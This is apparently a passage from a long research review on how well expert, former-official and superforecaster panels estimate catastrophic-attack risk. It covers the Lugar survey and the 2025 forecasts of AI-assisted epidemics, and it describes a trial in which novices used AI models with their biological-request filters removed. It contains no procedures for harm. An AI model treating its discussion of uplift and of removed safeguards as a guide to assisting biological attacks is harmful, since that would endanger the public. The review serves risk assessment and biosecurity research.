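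Friedman's results don't show whether panel organisers should raise or lower former officials' very low estimates to correct for bias. Statements that officials gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, which suggests that overconfidence makes low estimates too low. But the officials also leaned towards believing whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked half of one group whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Across 280 such pairs, the average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%. A 2% estimate for an AI-assisted epidemic could therefore be too low because the official was overconfident, or too high because the question made the event easy to imagine.

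Training is easier to recommend. Friedman had a random group of officials spend about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been. They then scored 0.274, which was better than the other officials' 0.291. Organisers could easily give every panelist the same warning, but a warning that moves people towards 50% would be harmful on a question about a rare catastrophe.

### Specialists and slow-moving questions

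Most of this evidence concerns events within a year or facts that someone could check at once. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, covers forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years, which Tetlock collected from specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997. The last of them could be checked in 2022. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders.

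The study measured expertise rather than access to secrets. It defined specialists as people who had postgraduate training in a relevant subject and saw the topic as central to their professional identity. Tetlock and colleagues could not find out who had seen, for example, satellite photographs of North Korean reactors. They also list serious weaknesses, including small samples, a flawed probability scale and too little time for the forecasters to think. Still, the result counts against a strong version of the dispensability claim, that a skilled generalist can replace a specialist on any subject. Nuclear programmes take years and need particular materials and facilities, so someone who studies them may notice signs that a generalist would miss.

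The events in this study were also about as rare as the ones that risk panels consider. Tetlock and colleagues chose outcomes that change in roughly 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. If the yearly risk of an epidemic attack is 0.3% and stays the same, the risk over 25 years is

1 − 0.997²⁵ ≈ 7%.

Researchers can score a separate forecast for each country, but only one for whether the world has an AI-assisted epidemic. Even with many countries, a single event could change the ranking. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, the specialists' lead grew, and when they assumed a nuclear war, it disappeared.

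### The Soviet programme and the Iraq estimate

Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that US agencies do not systematically score their own estimates. Critics therefore tend to judge those estimates by a few famous cases. These cases show how access can help or mislead, but not how often it helps.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. US intelligence suspected a leak from a military site, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist without access to the full intelligence, found the Soviet account plausible in the 1980s, but his team's fieldwork later confirmed the leak. Western officials had been right about Sverdlovsk, but they didn't understand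 the size of the programme until insiders defected. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Soviet research institute, reached Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, a senior manager, reached the United States in 1992. For some time after Pasechnik arrived, people with access to his account knew things that forecasters could not have worked out from newspapers.

In October 2002 US agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Part of the nuclear case depended on aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to import. Analysts concluded that the tubes were for enriching uranium, although Friedman notes that there was also evidence they were for conventional rockets, as they turned out to be. Specialists at the US Department of Energy, who had access to much of the same intelligence, had doubted the uranium explanation from the start. By March 2003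 international inspectors were saying in public that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, so an outsider who believed them would have done better than the official estimate.

Pasechnik had worked inside the Soviet programme he described. Analysts studying Iraq had only fragments, which they interpreted in light of what they already believed. A clearance gives access to both first-hand accounts and fragments, but the files may not contain the decisive fact. Before 1989, a cleared analyst and a good outside forecaster would both have underestimated the Soviet programme.

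### What carries over to AI misuse

The tournaments covered events that the press would report. Even on the classified market, the administrators settled questions mainly using sources such as BBC News, Reuters and The Economist. So outsiders could follow the same events as the analysts, often on the same day, which they can't do with covert weapons work.

An average over many questions can also hide the few on which secrets matter. Suppose that secret reports were decisive for 5 of the 139 questions in Goldstein's comparison and moved a correct forecast from 50% to 90%. The Brier score on each of those questions would fall from 0.25 to 0.01, but the average over all 139 would fall by only

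5 × 0.24 ÷ 139 ≈ 0.009.

Researchers could easily miss a difference this small. But if one of the five questions was whether a group would carry out a major attack, the secret would have been far more useful to a government than the score indicates.

Forecasters in the tournaments also answered many questions and saw the results within months, so they could learn from their mistakes and the organisers could identify who forecast well. Nobody can build a similar track record on catastrophic attacks. A superforecaster's skill at predicting elections and ceasefires may still help in forecasting AI misuse, but the tournaments did not test this.

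Of the steps in the winning method, extremizing transfers worst to estimates of AI misuse. A common version of the formula, given by Mandel and Barnes, raises the odds of a forecast to a power. A power of 2.2 worked best for the Canadian forecasts and turns 75% into about 92%. It would also turn a yearly risk of 0.3% into roughly 1 in 350,000, and a risk of 1.5% into about 1 in 10,000. The Canadian researchers could choose the power by checking it against more than a thousand outcomes. A panel on AI-assisted epidemics has no outcomes to check, so its organisers have no good reason to apply the formula.

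Other habits from the tournaments are more useful, such as breaking a question into parts, looking for similar cases and changing one's mind in small steps when new evidence arrives. These habits should work well for the public parts of an estimate, such as how quickly AI systems improve or whether DNA suppliers will check more of their customers. They work less well for the attempt rate, because good forecasters usually start from a base rate and the record of past attempts is partly classified.

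As the analyst's case showed, a few more failed plots would matter little, but a capable group active now could raise the risk many times over. Neither a superforecaster nor a former official who left government before the group formed could know about it.

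## Earlier expert panels on attacks with weapons of mass destruction

Former officials were estimating the probability of catastrophic attacks long before anyone asked them about AI. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) contains the probabilities that a panel of security specialists gave for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. Richard Lugar chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee and, with Senator Sam Nunn, had created the programme that helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. The deadlines for all the attack forecasts have passed, so we can compare the forecasts with events.

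### The forecasts

Lugar sent out 132 questionnaires in late 2004 and early 2005 and got 85 back. He promised that he would print the respondents' names but would not link anyone to an answer. For biology, he asked for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities", and he used almost the same words for chemical weapons. The nuclear question covered any attack with a nuclear explosion, by terrorists or by a government. The radiological question covered an attack that affected a large part of a city with a dirty bomb, a device that scatters radioactive material.

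| Type of attack | Mean, next 5 years | Mean, next 10 years | Median, next 10 years | Range, next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 16.4% | 29.2% | 20% | 0–100% |
| Biological | 19.7% | 32.6% | 20% | 0–100% |
| Chemical | 20.1% | 30.5% | 15% | 0–100% |
| Radiological | 27.1% | 39.8% | 40% | 0–100% |

Most of the means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Four people were certain that a nuclear attack would happen within ten years. Three put the ten-year risk of biological terrorism below 4%, and four put it at 97% or more.

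The reported median for a chemical attack is probably a mistake. According to a later reading of Lugar's bar charts, only 35 of the 80 people who answered that question gave less than 20%, so the median should be at least 20%.

A 20% risk over ten years, spread evenly, is

1 − 0.8^(1/10) ≈ 2.2% a year.

The hypothetical CIA analyst who estimated 2% when colleagues estimated 0.3% would have been near the middle of Lugar's panel. The analyst's estimate and the panel's aren't directly comparable, because an attack can cause "numerous fatalities" without starting an epidemic, but the panel's respondents clearly did not consider 2% alarming.

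### Who answered

Almost twenty years later, researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory revisited the survey in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024). Dan Diller, who had worked on the survey with Lugar, told them it was meant as a "hearing" of experts whom the senator and his staff had selected. Lugar telephoned some of them personally to encourage them to reply. This helped produce a good response rate, but it also means that the results reflect the views of people Lugar knew and respected and cannot be generalized to security specialists as a whole.

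Lugar did not say how many respondents were former officials. His list has 83 names, without job titles. Going by their public careers, at least 30 had held US government posts in defence, diplomacy or intelligence, including two former defence secretaries, William Cohen and Frank Carlucci, and a former director of the CIA, James Woolsey. The list also includes journalists, academics, foreign politicians and the physicist and disarmament campaigner Joseph Rotblat. Digges (2005), writing for the Bellona Foundation, reported that this environmental group had also taken part.

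Some of the former officials had much more recent knowledge than others. Woolsey had left the CIA in early 1995, ten years before the survey. David Kay had led the American search for weapons in Iraq until January 2004, less than a year before Lugar began sending out questionnaires. Lugar left out officials then serving in the administration, although a few respondents took government jobs after answering.

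Lugar published no comparison of the answers from recent officials, older officials and people who had never had classified access. Such a comparison would have been a small test of whether former officials bring secret facts or trained judgement to a panel. Researchers preparing a paper on nuclear terrorism for a University of Washington course asked his office for the individual answers with the names removed, but the office refused on privacy grounds. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) describes the request and refusal in an appendix on works that cite the survey.

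Lugar tried to recruit from both the political left and the right, but his panel may still have leaned towards pessimism about terrorism. Scholars of unconventional terrorism commonly divide into pessimists, optimists and a pragmatic group between them, all working from the same few cases. Lugar's list includes three prominent pessimists, Graham Allison, Ashton Carter and Richard Falkenrath, but not prominent optimists such as Brian Michael Jenkins, Milton Leitenberg and John Mueller, though he may have invited some of them and been turned down. Answers to other questions also suggest that the panel leaned towards pessimism. None of the 84 people who answered the question on spending thought their country spent too much on preventing the spread of these weapons, and 27 of the 85 respondents named Lugar's own programme, or one of its aims, as the world's top priority.

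### Problems with the questions and answers

Booker and colleagues point out that no respondent could have been an expert on everything Lugar asked about, yet almost everyone answered almost every question. Someone who had spent a career on Russian warheads also gave a probability for chemical terrorism. In the published average, that guess counts as much as a chemical weapons specialist's answer.

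Lugar asked respondents for one number but not for their reasons. A respondent who wrote 20% might have meant "between 15% and 25%" or "anywhere from 1% to 60%". He also did not define "major" or "numerous", so two people with the same views about terrorists could have given different probabilities because they had different death tolls in mind.

His charts also put every answer above zero and below 10% into a single bar, so they hide the same small differences as the Canadian analysts' scale did. Booker and colleagues suggest offering a scale in powers of ten to specialists who think in those terms.

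They also noticed that answers clustered around 50%. On the ten-year nuclear question, 16.5% of respondents chose a figure from 50% to 59%, compared with 1.3% in each of the adjacent bands. Across all eight attack questions, the 50–59% band held 12.3% of the answers and the adjacent bands about 4% each. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea, and averaging treats those answers the same as considered estimates of 50%.

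These answers had a noticeable effect on the headline figures. About 13 of the 79 people who answered the ten-year nuclear question were in the 50–59% band. If all of them wrote exactly 50%, removing them changes the mean to

(79 × 29.2% − 13 × 50%) ÷ 66 ≈ 25.1%,

and the median falls from 20% to somewhere between 10% and 19%. Some of the 13 may really have believed that the risk was one in two. Organisers can find out by asking for a reason or a range.

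Booker and colleagues reconstructed 651 individual answers from the charts and found that the type of weapon and the length of the forecast explained only 8% of the variation. The other 92% came from differences between respondents, such as their experience, temperament or reading of the question, but Lugar did not collect the data that would show which.

The reanalysis also has weaknesses. It tests the averages as if each respondent had voted yes or no, which exaggerates the uncertainty when most answers are in between. The five-year and ten-year averages for the same weapon do not differ reliably on that test, but they do on a second test that uses the reconstructed answers.

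The authors also say that respondents made their ten-year forecasts too low to match their five-year ones. At first sight the biological figures support them. If the risk of 19.7% over five years continued for another five, the ten-year risk would be

1 − (1 − 0.197)² ≈ 35.5%,

and the respondents' average was 32.6%. But a gap in this direction is just what a divided panel should produce. Suppose one person gives 0% for five years and another gives 40%. Their average is 20%, which implies 36% over ten years. Taken separately, however, their ten-year figures should be 0% and 64%, which average 32%. Lugar's respondents may have been too pessimistic, but their averages fit together over time reasonably well.

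### Whether the attacks happened

Booker and colleagues state that none of the attacks in the survey had occurred by the time they wrote. This is clearly right for nuclear weapons and dirty bombs, and no major biological attack is publicly known.

The chemical case is less clear. In late 2006 and 2007, insurgents in Iraq set off a series of truck bombs carrying tanks of chlorine. The bombs killed dozens of people and the gas made hundreds ill, but most of the dead appear to have been killed by the explosions. Whether this was a major chemical attack with numerous fatalities depends on how strictly that description is read. The deadliest chemical attack of the period killed hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin at Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013. It does not count because Lugar's chemical question asked only about terrorists, and the United States and its allies held the Syrian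 government responsible.

The score depends heavily on who judges the outcome. If no chemical attack happened, the mean forecast of 30.5% has a Brier score of 0.305², or about 0.09. If the chlorine bombs count as one, the score is 0.695², or about 0.48, even though the respondents' knowledge of terrorism is the same. Lugar could have removed most of the doubt in advance by specifying a number of deaths and whether the chemical itself had to cause them.

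Suppose that the strict judge is right and all three ten-year forecasts, for nuclear, biological and chemical attacks, ended without an event. It is tempting to conclude that the panel was badly wrong. But if the three kinds of attack were independent, the mean forecasts gave a probability of

(1 − 0.292) × (1 − 0.326) × (1 − 0.305) ≈ 0.33

that none of them would happen. A quiet decade was therefore an outcome that the panel itself considered fairly likely. Adding the dirty bomb reduces the figure to about 20%.

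The attacks were probably not independent, as Lugar noted. A group able to carry out one might manage another, and good police work would make all of them less likely. When risks rise and fall together, a decade with no attack becomes more likely. In the extreme case, where a nuclear or chemical attack could happen only in a decade that also had a biological one, the chance of no attack would be 1 − 0.326, or 67%.

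Now take a sceptic who gave each of the three attacks a 5% chance. The sceptic expected a quiet decade with a probability of 0.95³, or about 86%. Someone who began with no preference between the sceptic and the panel's averages should, after the quiet decade, give the sceptic a probability of

0.86 ÷ (0.86 + 0.33) ≈ 72%.

That is a real shift, but 28% is still a lot of confidence to keep in the panel. Booker and colleagues find a similarly mild effect with a different method. When they combine the answers on nuclear attack with the fact that no such attack occurred, the ten-year average falls only from 29.2% to 23.2%. They present this only as an illustration because they distrust the survey as a starting point.

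Even so, they conclude that the respondents predicted poorly, partly because so few answered 0%. That standard is too harsh, because even a well-calibrated forecaster gives probabilities above zero to many events that never happen.

The years without an attack count heavily against the most alarmed respondents. The four who were certain of a nuclear attack within ten years were wrong. For the others, Booker and colleagues calculate the chance of four consecutive five-year periods without an attack as 52% if the risk in each period was 15%, but only 4% if it was 55%. Lugar asked only about the first five and ten years, so this calculation assumes that the respondents expected the danger to continue. On that assumption, the record rules out the highest estimates but provides little basis for choosing between 15% and 2%.

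### How later authors used the survey

Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll of the security community. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that had cited it by mid-2023 and classed 105 of them as uncritical. That label is slightly unfair to 15 of the 105, which raised some doubt before using the figures. The other 90, about three-quarters of the 119, expressed no reservation. Only 14 documents mentioned how widely the answers varied.

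Some authors dropped the warning and also changed the forecasts. The appendix by Baxter and colleagues quotes a 2005 paper that presents the 29.2% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, although the question covered attacks anywhere in the world. Lugar also suggested that the combined ten-year risk of all four kinds of attack might be as high as 70%, without explaining how he got the figure. Bellona reported this in a headline as a 70% chance of a nuclear terrorist act.

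Carl Bialik, a Wall Street Journal columnist, objected in July 2005 that arms experts tend to overstate risk because a bigger threat makes their expertise more valuable. He added that politicians who commission such surveys usually want to raise awareness, which alarming results help them do. The philosopher Michael Huemer later suggested, more charitably, that people who already worry about national security are more likely to make it their career. Both explanations could apply to a panel on AI misuse, but neither shows how much to lower anyone's forecast. Specialists may also worry because of what they have learned.

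### Later surveys of biological threats

In 2006, Amy Smithson, a weapons specialist who had answered Lugar's questionnaire, surveyed senior US decision makers about the biological threat. The Center for Strategic and International Studies published the survey. John Hamre, who ran that Washington think tank, had also answered Lugar's questionnaire. Agreement between two surveys is weaker evidence when people who answered the first go on to organise or publish the second.

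Nine years later, *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015), an article in Science, reported a more careful exercise. The US government was reviewing risky biological research, and to judge how dangerous such research is, officials need to know how likely anyone is to use biological weapons. Boddie and colleagues describe such assessments as full of uncertainty. They used a Delphi survey, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Anonymity is meant to stop junior members from deferring to famous ones. The Department of Homeland Security, which also produced a classified assessment of bioterrorism risk, supported the study.

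The panel had 59 American experts. Crystal Boddie presented the results to a meeting of the countries that have signed the treaty against biological weapons. Her slides, *Assessing the Biological Threat* (Boddie, 2015), list the experts' fields, which ranged from biological science, public health and veterinary medicine to defence, counterterrorism and arms control. Even after a second round and a chance to see the group's answers, the experts disagreed widely about the chance of a large-scale biological attack within ten years.

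The experts did agree on who was more likely to attack. They rated use by a state as significantly less likely than use by terrorists or other non-state groups, and open use by a state as especially unlikely. They rated religious extremists as the most likely attackers, but not by a reliable margin over violent political groups or disgruntled individuals. This ranking is consistent with the US State Department's concerns about weapons programmes in Russia, North Korea and elsewhere, because a state may build a weapon it never intends to use.

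Boddie and her colleagues also asked how likely it was that intelligence would give a usable warning of a biological attack. Answers varied widely, and none was above 75%. Former intelligence officials should have had an advantage on this question, since they know roughly how agencies learn of plots. A comparison of their answers with the biologists' would have been more informative than the overall average, but the presentation gives results only for the whole panel, so it offers no evidence that a security background made a difference.

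Lugar's respondents answered only once and never saw one another's answers. Boddie's experts saw one another's answers and then had a second round, as did participants in the much later Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who could also argue with one another. Disagreement that remains after this is less likely to come from misunderstanding the question and more likely to come from different beliefs about terrorists.

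### Why such forecasts err, and whether warnings prevent attacks

In December 2008, a US congressional commission led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent forecast that it was "more likely than not that a weapon of mass destruction will be used" by terrorists somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 (quoted in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a critique of common beliefs about bioterrorism). No terrorist attack that clearly fits this description took place by then. According to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, the text of the commission's report arguably did not support the prediction. When the commission repeated its warning in early 2010, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Biological Threats* (2010) disagreed.

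Several habits of thought can push such forecasts upwards. People judge an event to be more likely when they can easily recall a similar one, and Lugar's respondents answered about three years after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. Detailed stories have a similar effect. President Clinton was so struck by *The Cobra Event*, a 1997 novel about a biological attack on New York, that he asked officials how realistic it was. Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine, but it can only lower the probability of the whole sequence. The likelihood of an AI system guiding a lone attacker through every stage to an epidemic can be overestimated in the same way, because all the stages have to succeed.

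The same habits can also make forecasts too low. Before September 2001, few people could picture hijackers flying airliners into skyscrapers, and it was easy to dismiss an attack without precedent. Someone who knows only of Aum Shinrikyo's failures may conclude that all terrorists will fail with biological weapons. Specialists are as prone to these errors as anyone else, and people who have publicly taken a pessimistic or optimistic position tend to notice the evidence that supports it. Lowering every expert forecast would therefore replace one bias with another.

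Defenders of the warnings reply that the commission's forecast began with a condition, "Unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", and that governments did spend heavily on biodefence, border checks and the security of nuclear material in those years. If a warning leads to action that prevents an attack, the forecast will look wrong even though the warning was useful.

Government action may have prevented some attacks, but that excuses some forecasts more than others. The commission predicted what would happen without decisive action, so its forecast can't be scored until someone decides whether the action taken was decisive. Lugar asked for the probability of an attack with no such condition. Governments were bound to respond to the threat in some way, and a good forecaster would have lowered the estimate to account for that.

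There is also little sign that Lugar's survey led to much prevention. Booker and colleagues found no official policy document from Congress or the executive branch that cited it, and only three federal documents that mentioned it, two of them records of hearings. Other warnings may have had more influence, but to show this, a researcher would need cases in which a particular measure stopped a particular group, and agencies often keep those cases secret.

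## Surveys of specialists and superforecasters on AI and epidemics

Lugar asked his respondents how likely an attack was, but not what would make it more or less likely. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and superforecasters, asked a panel the second question between December 2024 and February 2025, and Williams and colleagues published the results in July 2025. Researchers have since checked forecasts of how fast AI would progress and how much it would help beginners, and found that most forecasters got both wrong, overestimating one and underestimating the other.

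### The 2025 survey

The panel had 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters. The institute recruited specialists from leading molecular biology laboratories, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. It chose the superforecasters for their results in geopolitical tournaments. Twenty-seven of the specialists reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in only one. More than three-quarters had a doctorate, most often in biology or medicine.

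In their summary of the study, Williams and colleagues describe these backgrounds but don't mention security clearances or government service. Some of the biosecurity specialists have probably worked for a government, but readers can't tell whether those specialists answered differently from the others. The surveys by Lugar and Boddie have the same limitation.

Each panelist first estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. An epidemic that did more than $1 trillion in damage also counted, according to the blog post *AI and Biological Risk*. The panelists then estimated the risk again for each of 13 things that AI might be able to do, assuming that tests in early 2026 had shown AI could do it.

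In one scenario, panelists had to assume that AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about why laboratory experiments with viruses go wrong. Panelists gave their highest estimates for a scenario in which AI had several abilities that helped non-experts at more than one stage of an attack.

| Assumption about AI | Specialists' median | Superforecasters' median |
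|---|---|---|
| None (baseline risk) | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| AI matches a top virology team on the test | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| AI helps non-experts at several stages | 2.3% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the specialists' and superforecasters' results as similar. That is true of the baseline, but the virology scenario raised the specialists' median fivefold and less than doubled the superforecasters'. In the combined scenario, both medians rose almost eightfold. The superforecasters apparently gave less weight to a high score on a written test than to evidence of non-experts succeeding at practical work. There were only 22 superforecasters, so the difference could be partly luck, but later laboratory evidence gives some support to their caution.

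The similar baselines are also a little surprising. Williams reported in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did. The exception was natural epidemics, where the superforecasters' median was slightly higher.

The specialists' answers are not entirely consistent. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, but at 1.5% if AI succeeded on the virology test, which sounds far less dangerous. The difference may be noise. The specialists may instead have reasoned that a model with such a high test score would also help trained scientists, or many of them may have read each scenario as "AI has become dangerous" and given roughly the same figure each time.

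The influenza scenario was also the starting point for a question about safeguards. Panelists had to imagine a rule that the most advanced models stay proprietary, so that outsiders can't download and alter them, along with protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. They also had to imagine that major economies required companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. With all of this in place, the specialists' median fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. The measures removed

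(1.25 − 0.4) ÷ (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 89%

of the increase over the baseline. The comparison with 0.3% flatters the safeguards slightly, because DNA screening should also prevent some attacks that don't involve AI, and would therefore lower the baseline too.

The 0.4% figure is not a suitable estimate of the present risk. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, points out that existing US rules on DNA screening do not bind every private supplier. Some developers also release capable models for anyone to download, and *AI and Biological Risk* argued in 2025 that such models could probably already help experts.

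### Accidents and attacks in one number

The panelists estimated the risk of a "human-caused" epidemic. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later study from the same institute by Parry, Williams and colleagues, uses that term for both accidental and intentional releases, so it covers a virus that escapes from a well-run university laboratory as well as one that a terrorist releases.

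Accidents could account for much of the baseline. Suppose a panelist gives a 20% chance to the theory that Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident and can think of no other human-caused epidemic of that size in the past sixty years. The panelist's average is then 0.2 epidemics in sixty years, or

0.2 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.3% a year.

That matches the specialists' median without counting any terrorist attacks. We don't know whether anyone on the panel reasoned this way, but two panelists with the same views on terrorism could give very different baselines because they disagree about Covid-19.

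Combining accidental and deliberate epidemics also affects how to interpret the fivefold increase. If half of the 0.3% comes from accidents and AI doesn't change that half, the risk of a deliberate epidemic has to rise ninefold, from 0.15% to 1.35%, for the total to reach 1.5%. But AI might also cause more accidents by helping more people with little training work with viruses. We can't tell from the total which of these the specialists had in mind.

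Combining accidents and attacks in one question makes the hypothetical CIA analyst's 2% even harder to interpret, because readers can't tell whether it reflects worry about terrorists or strong views about Covid-19. Organisers could easily fix this by asking about accidents and attacks separately.

### Why the fivefold increase is not an effect of AI

TIME reported the study in July 2025 under a headline that said today's AI "could make pandemics 5 times more likely". That figure came from specialists' answers to a question about a hypothetical future, not from a measurement. The difference between their two answers also reflects more than the harm the AI system itself would do.

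A conditional forecast can't isolate the effect of a single AI skill, whereas an experiment could in principle do so by giving the skill to some people and not to others. A panelist who expected AI to match top virologists in 2032, and is asked to imagine that it did so by early 2026, must also assume that AI is progressing much faster than expected. By 2028 there would be still better models, made by more companies, and perhaps better robots for laboratory work. The panelist should raise their estimate of the risk for all of these reasons, even if the virology skill alone would do little.

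The "fivefold" figure also doesn't show how the change varied between panelists. It is the ratio of two medians, and the middle panelist may not be the same person in both sets of answers, so the typical panelist's own increase could have been larger or smaller.

The two medians still tell us something about the panelists' expectations. Take one person who gives both figures, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI reaches the threshold by early 2026. The overall figure has to be an average of the risk with and without that event,

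0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r,

where p is the chance that AI reaches the threshold in time and r is the risk if it doesn't. Since r can't be negative, p can be at most 20%. This person's 0.3% therefore depends on the belief that the AI breakthrough probably won't come so soon. If it does come, the person should abandon the 0.3%.

### The virology test and its missed date

Most participants in the 2025 survey expected AI to match a top team of virologists only after 2030, and many of their forecasts for the capabilities in the survey fell between 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, found that OpenAI's model o3 had matched such a team by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The researchers think AI had probably also reached a second threshold, strong performance on long written questions about biological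 threats.

The test is hard even for professionals. Many questions have several correct answers, and a person scores only by choosing all of them and no others. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, while o3 scored 43.8% on the test, according to *AI and Biological Risk*. o3 also beat 94% of individual virologists on questions matched to each one's specialty. Panelists who knew how badly skilled scientists did may have assumed that AI would need many years to do well.

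The research literature also gave them little idea of how fast the models were improving. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review that appeared in the month the survey began, described the existing studies of AI and biological risk as nascent and often speculative, with weaknesses in methods and transparency.

Classified files would hardly have helped the panelists here. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, who co-wrote the study, was already testing AI models on virology questions, but TIME reports that the forecasters didn't know about his work. Staff at the AI companies would also have known more than the panelists about models close to release. A panel without anyone from an AI company or a testing group could lack private information that matters as much as an intelligence report. Organisers can get this information more easily because they can ask a company for early results under a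 confidentiality agreement, whereas no intelligence agency would sign one.

If the specialists held to their answers about the virology test, their estimates should have risen towards 1.5% once the result was public. The institute told TIME that it planned to survey them again to check, but that this would take months. A different panel gives a rough indication. Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for almost the same baseline risk in a study that began in August 2025 at the earliest, several months after SecureBio published the test results, and the median estimate was 0.3%.

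One possible explanation is that the second panel, with 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists, had a larger share of superforecasters, whose estimate for the virology scenario had been only 0.7%. Some members may also not have heard about the test. Still, the second median did not show even a doubling, let alone a fivefold increase. I think the most likely explanation is that people overstate how much an imagined result would change their minds, because it seems more dramatic in a survey question than in the news.

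This finding makes it harder to use such panels to warn of rising risk. A company might commit to adding safeguards when AI reaches a skill that specialists associate with a 1.5% risk. But if specialists still estimate the risk at 0.3% after AI reaches that skill, the company has to decide which estimate to believe.

### A laboratory trial with novices

A model can score well on virology questions and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI's effect on biological work, ran a randomized trial with 153 volunteers from the Boston area who had almost no such experience (Hong, Kleinman et al. 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The trial randomly assigned 76 volunteers to use only the internet and gave the other 77 access to both the internet and the latest AI models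 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

The volunteers worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training, a short course on using AI and a list of goals, but no instructions on how to reach them. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

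Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI more than doubling the chance of success or cutting it to about a quarter.

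Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, but far fewer did. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which at such low rates is close to a doubling of the success rate. To have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 5% from one of 10%, a trial would need about 430 people in each group.

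The separate tasks are more informative because more people completed them. In the AI group, 69% grew cells and 18% produced the virus, compared with 55% and 12% of the internet group. The AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA, with 16% succeeding against 18%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that people with AI also did better at almost every smaller step within the tasks. Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks, including two outside the core, in one statistical model, and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis makes better use of the data than the main result, but it deserves less weight because they made it after seeing the results. Together, the two suggest that AI gave modest help and probably not a great deal.

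A determined person could probably have got more out of the same models. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could have analysed photographs of a failing experiment. The models also often made mistakes about which DNA pieces to use, and a novice had no way of noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to copy a hand movement from a video than from text.

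Active Site's study was also easier than a real attack in some ways. It paid volunteers by the hour and gave them a fully equipped laboratory, with all the materials they needed somewhere on the shelves. Someone planning an attack would have to find a place to work, buy supplies without alarming anyone and keep going for months. Even with pay and a legal purpose, 25 of the 153 volunteers dropped out or missed too many sessions.

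Some of the same people worked on more than one of these studies. Luca Righetti, whose six-parameter risk model depends on estimates of uplift, co-authored both the 2025 survey and the trial. One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, which had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Active Site registered its main measure before the trial and its analysis plan before anyone knew which group had done better, which limits how much any of these people could have shaped the result. But when the same small circle designs both a survey and a trial, the two will tend to cover the same threat, in this case the untrained individual with a chatbot.

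### How the forecasters did

Active Site told the Forecasting Research Institute about the trial before the results were known, so Parry and colleagues could ask their 77 forecasters to predict them. The biosecurity specialists' predictions fell between those of the other two groups, whose medians are given below.

| Forecasters | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
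| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

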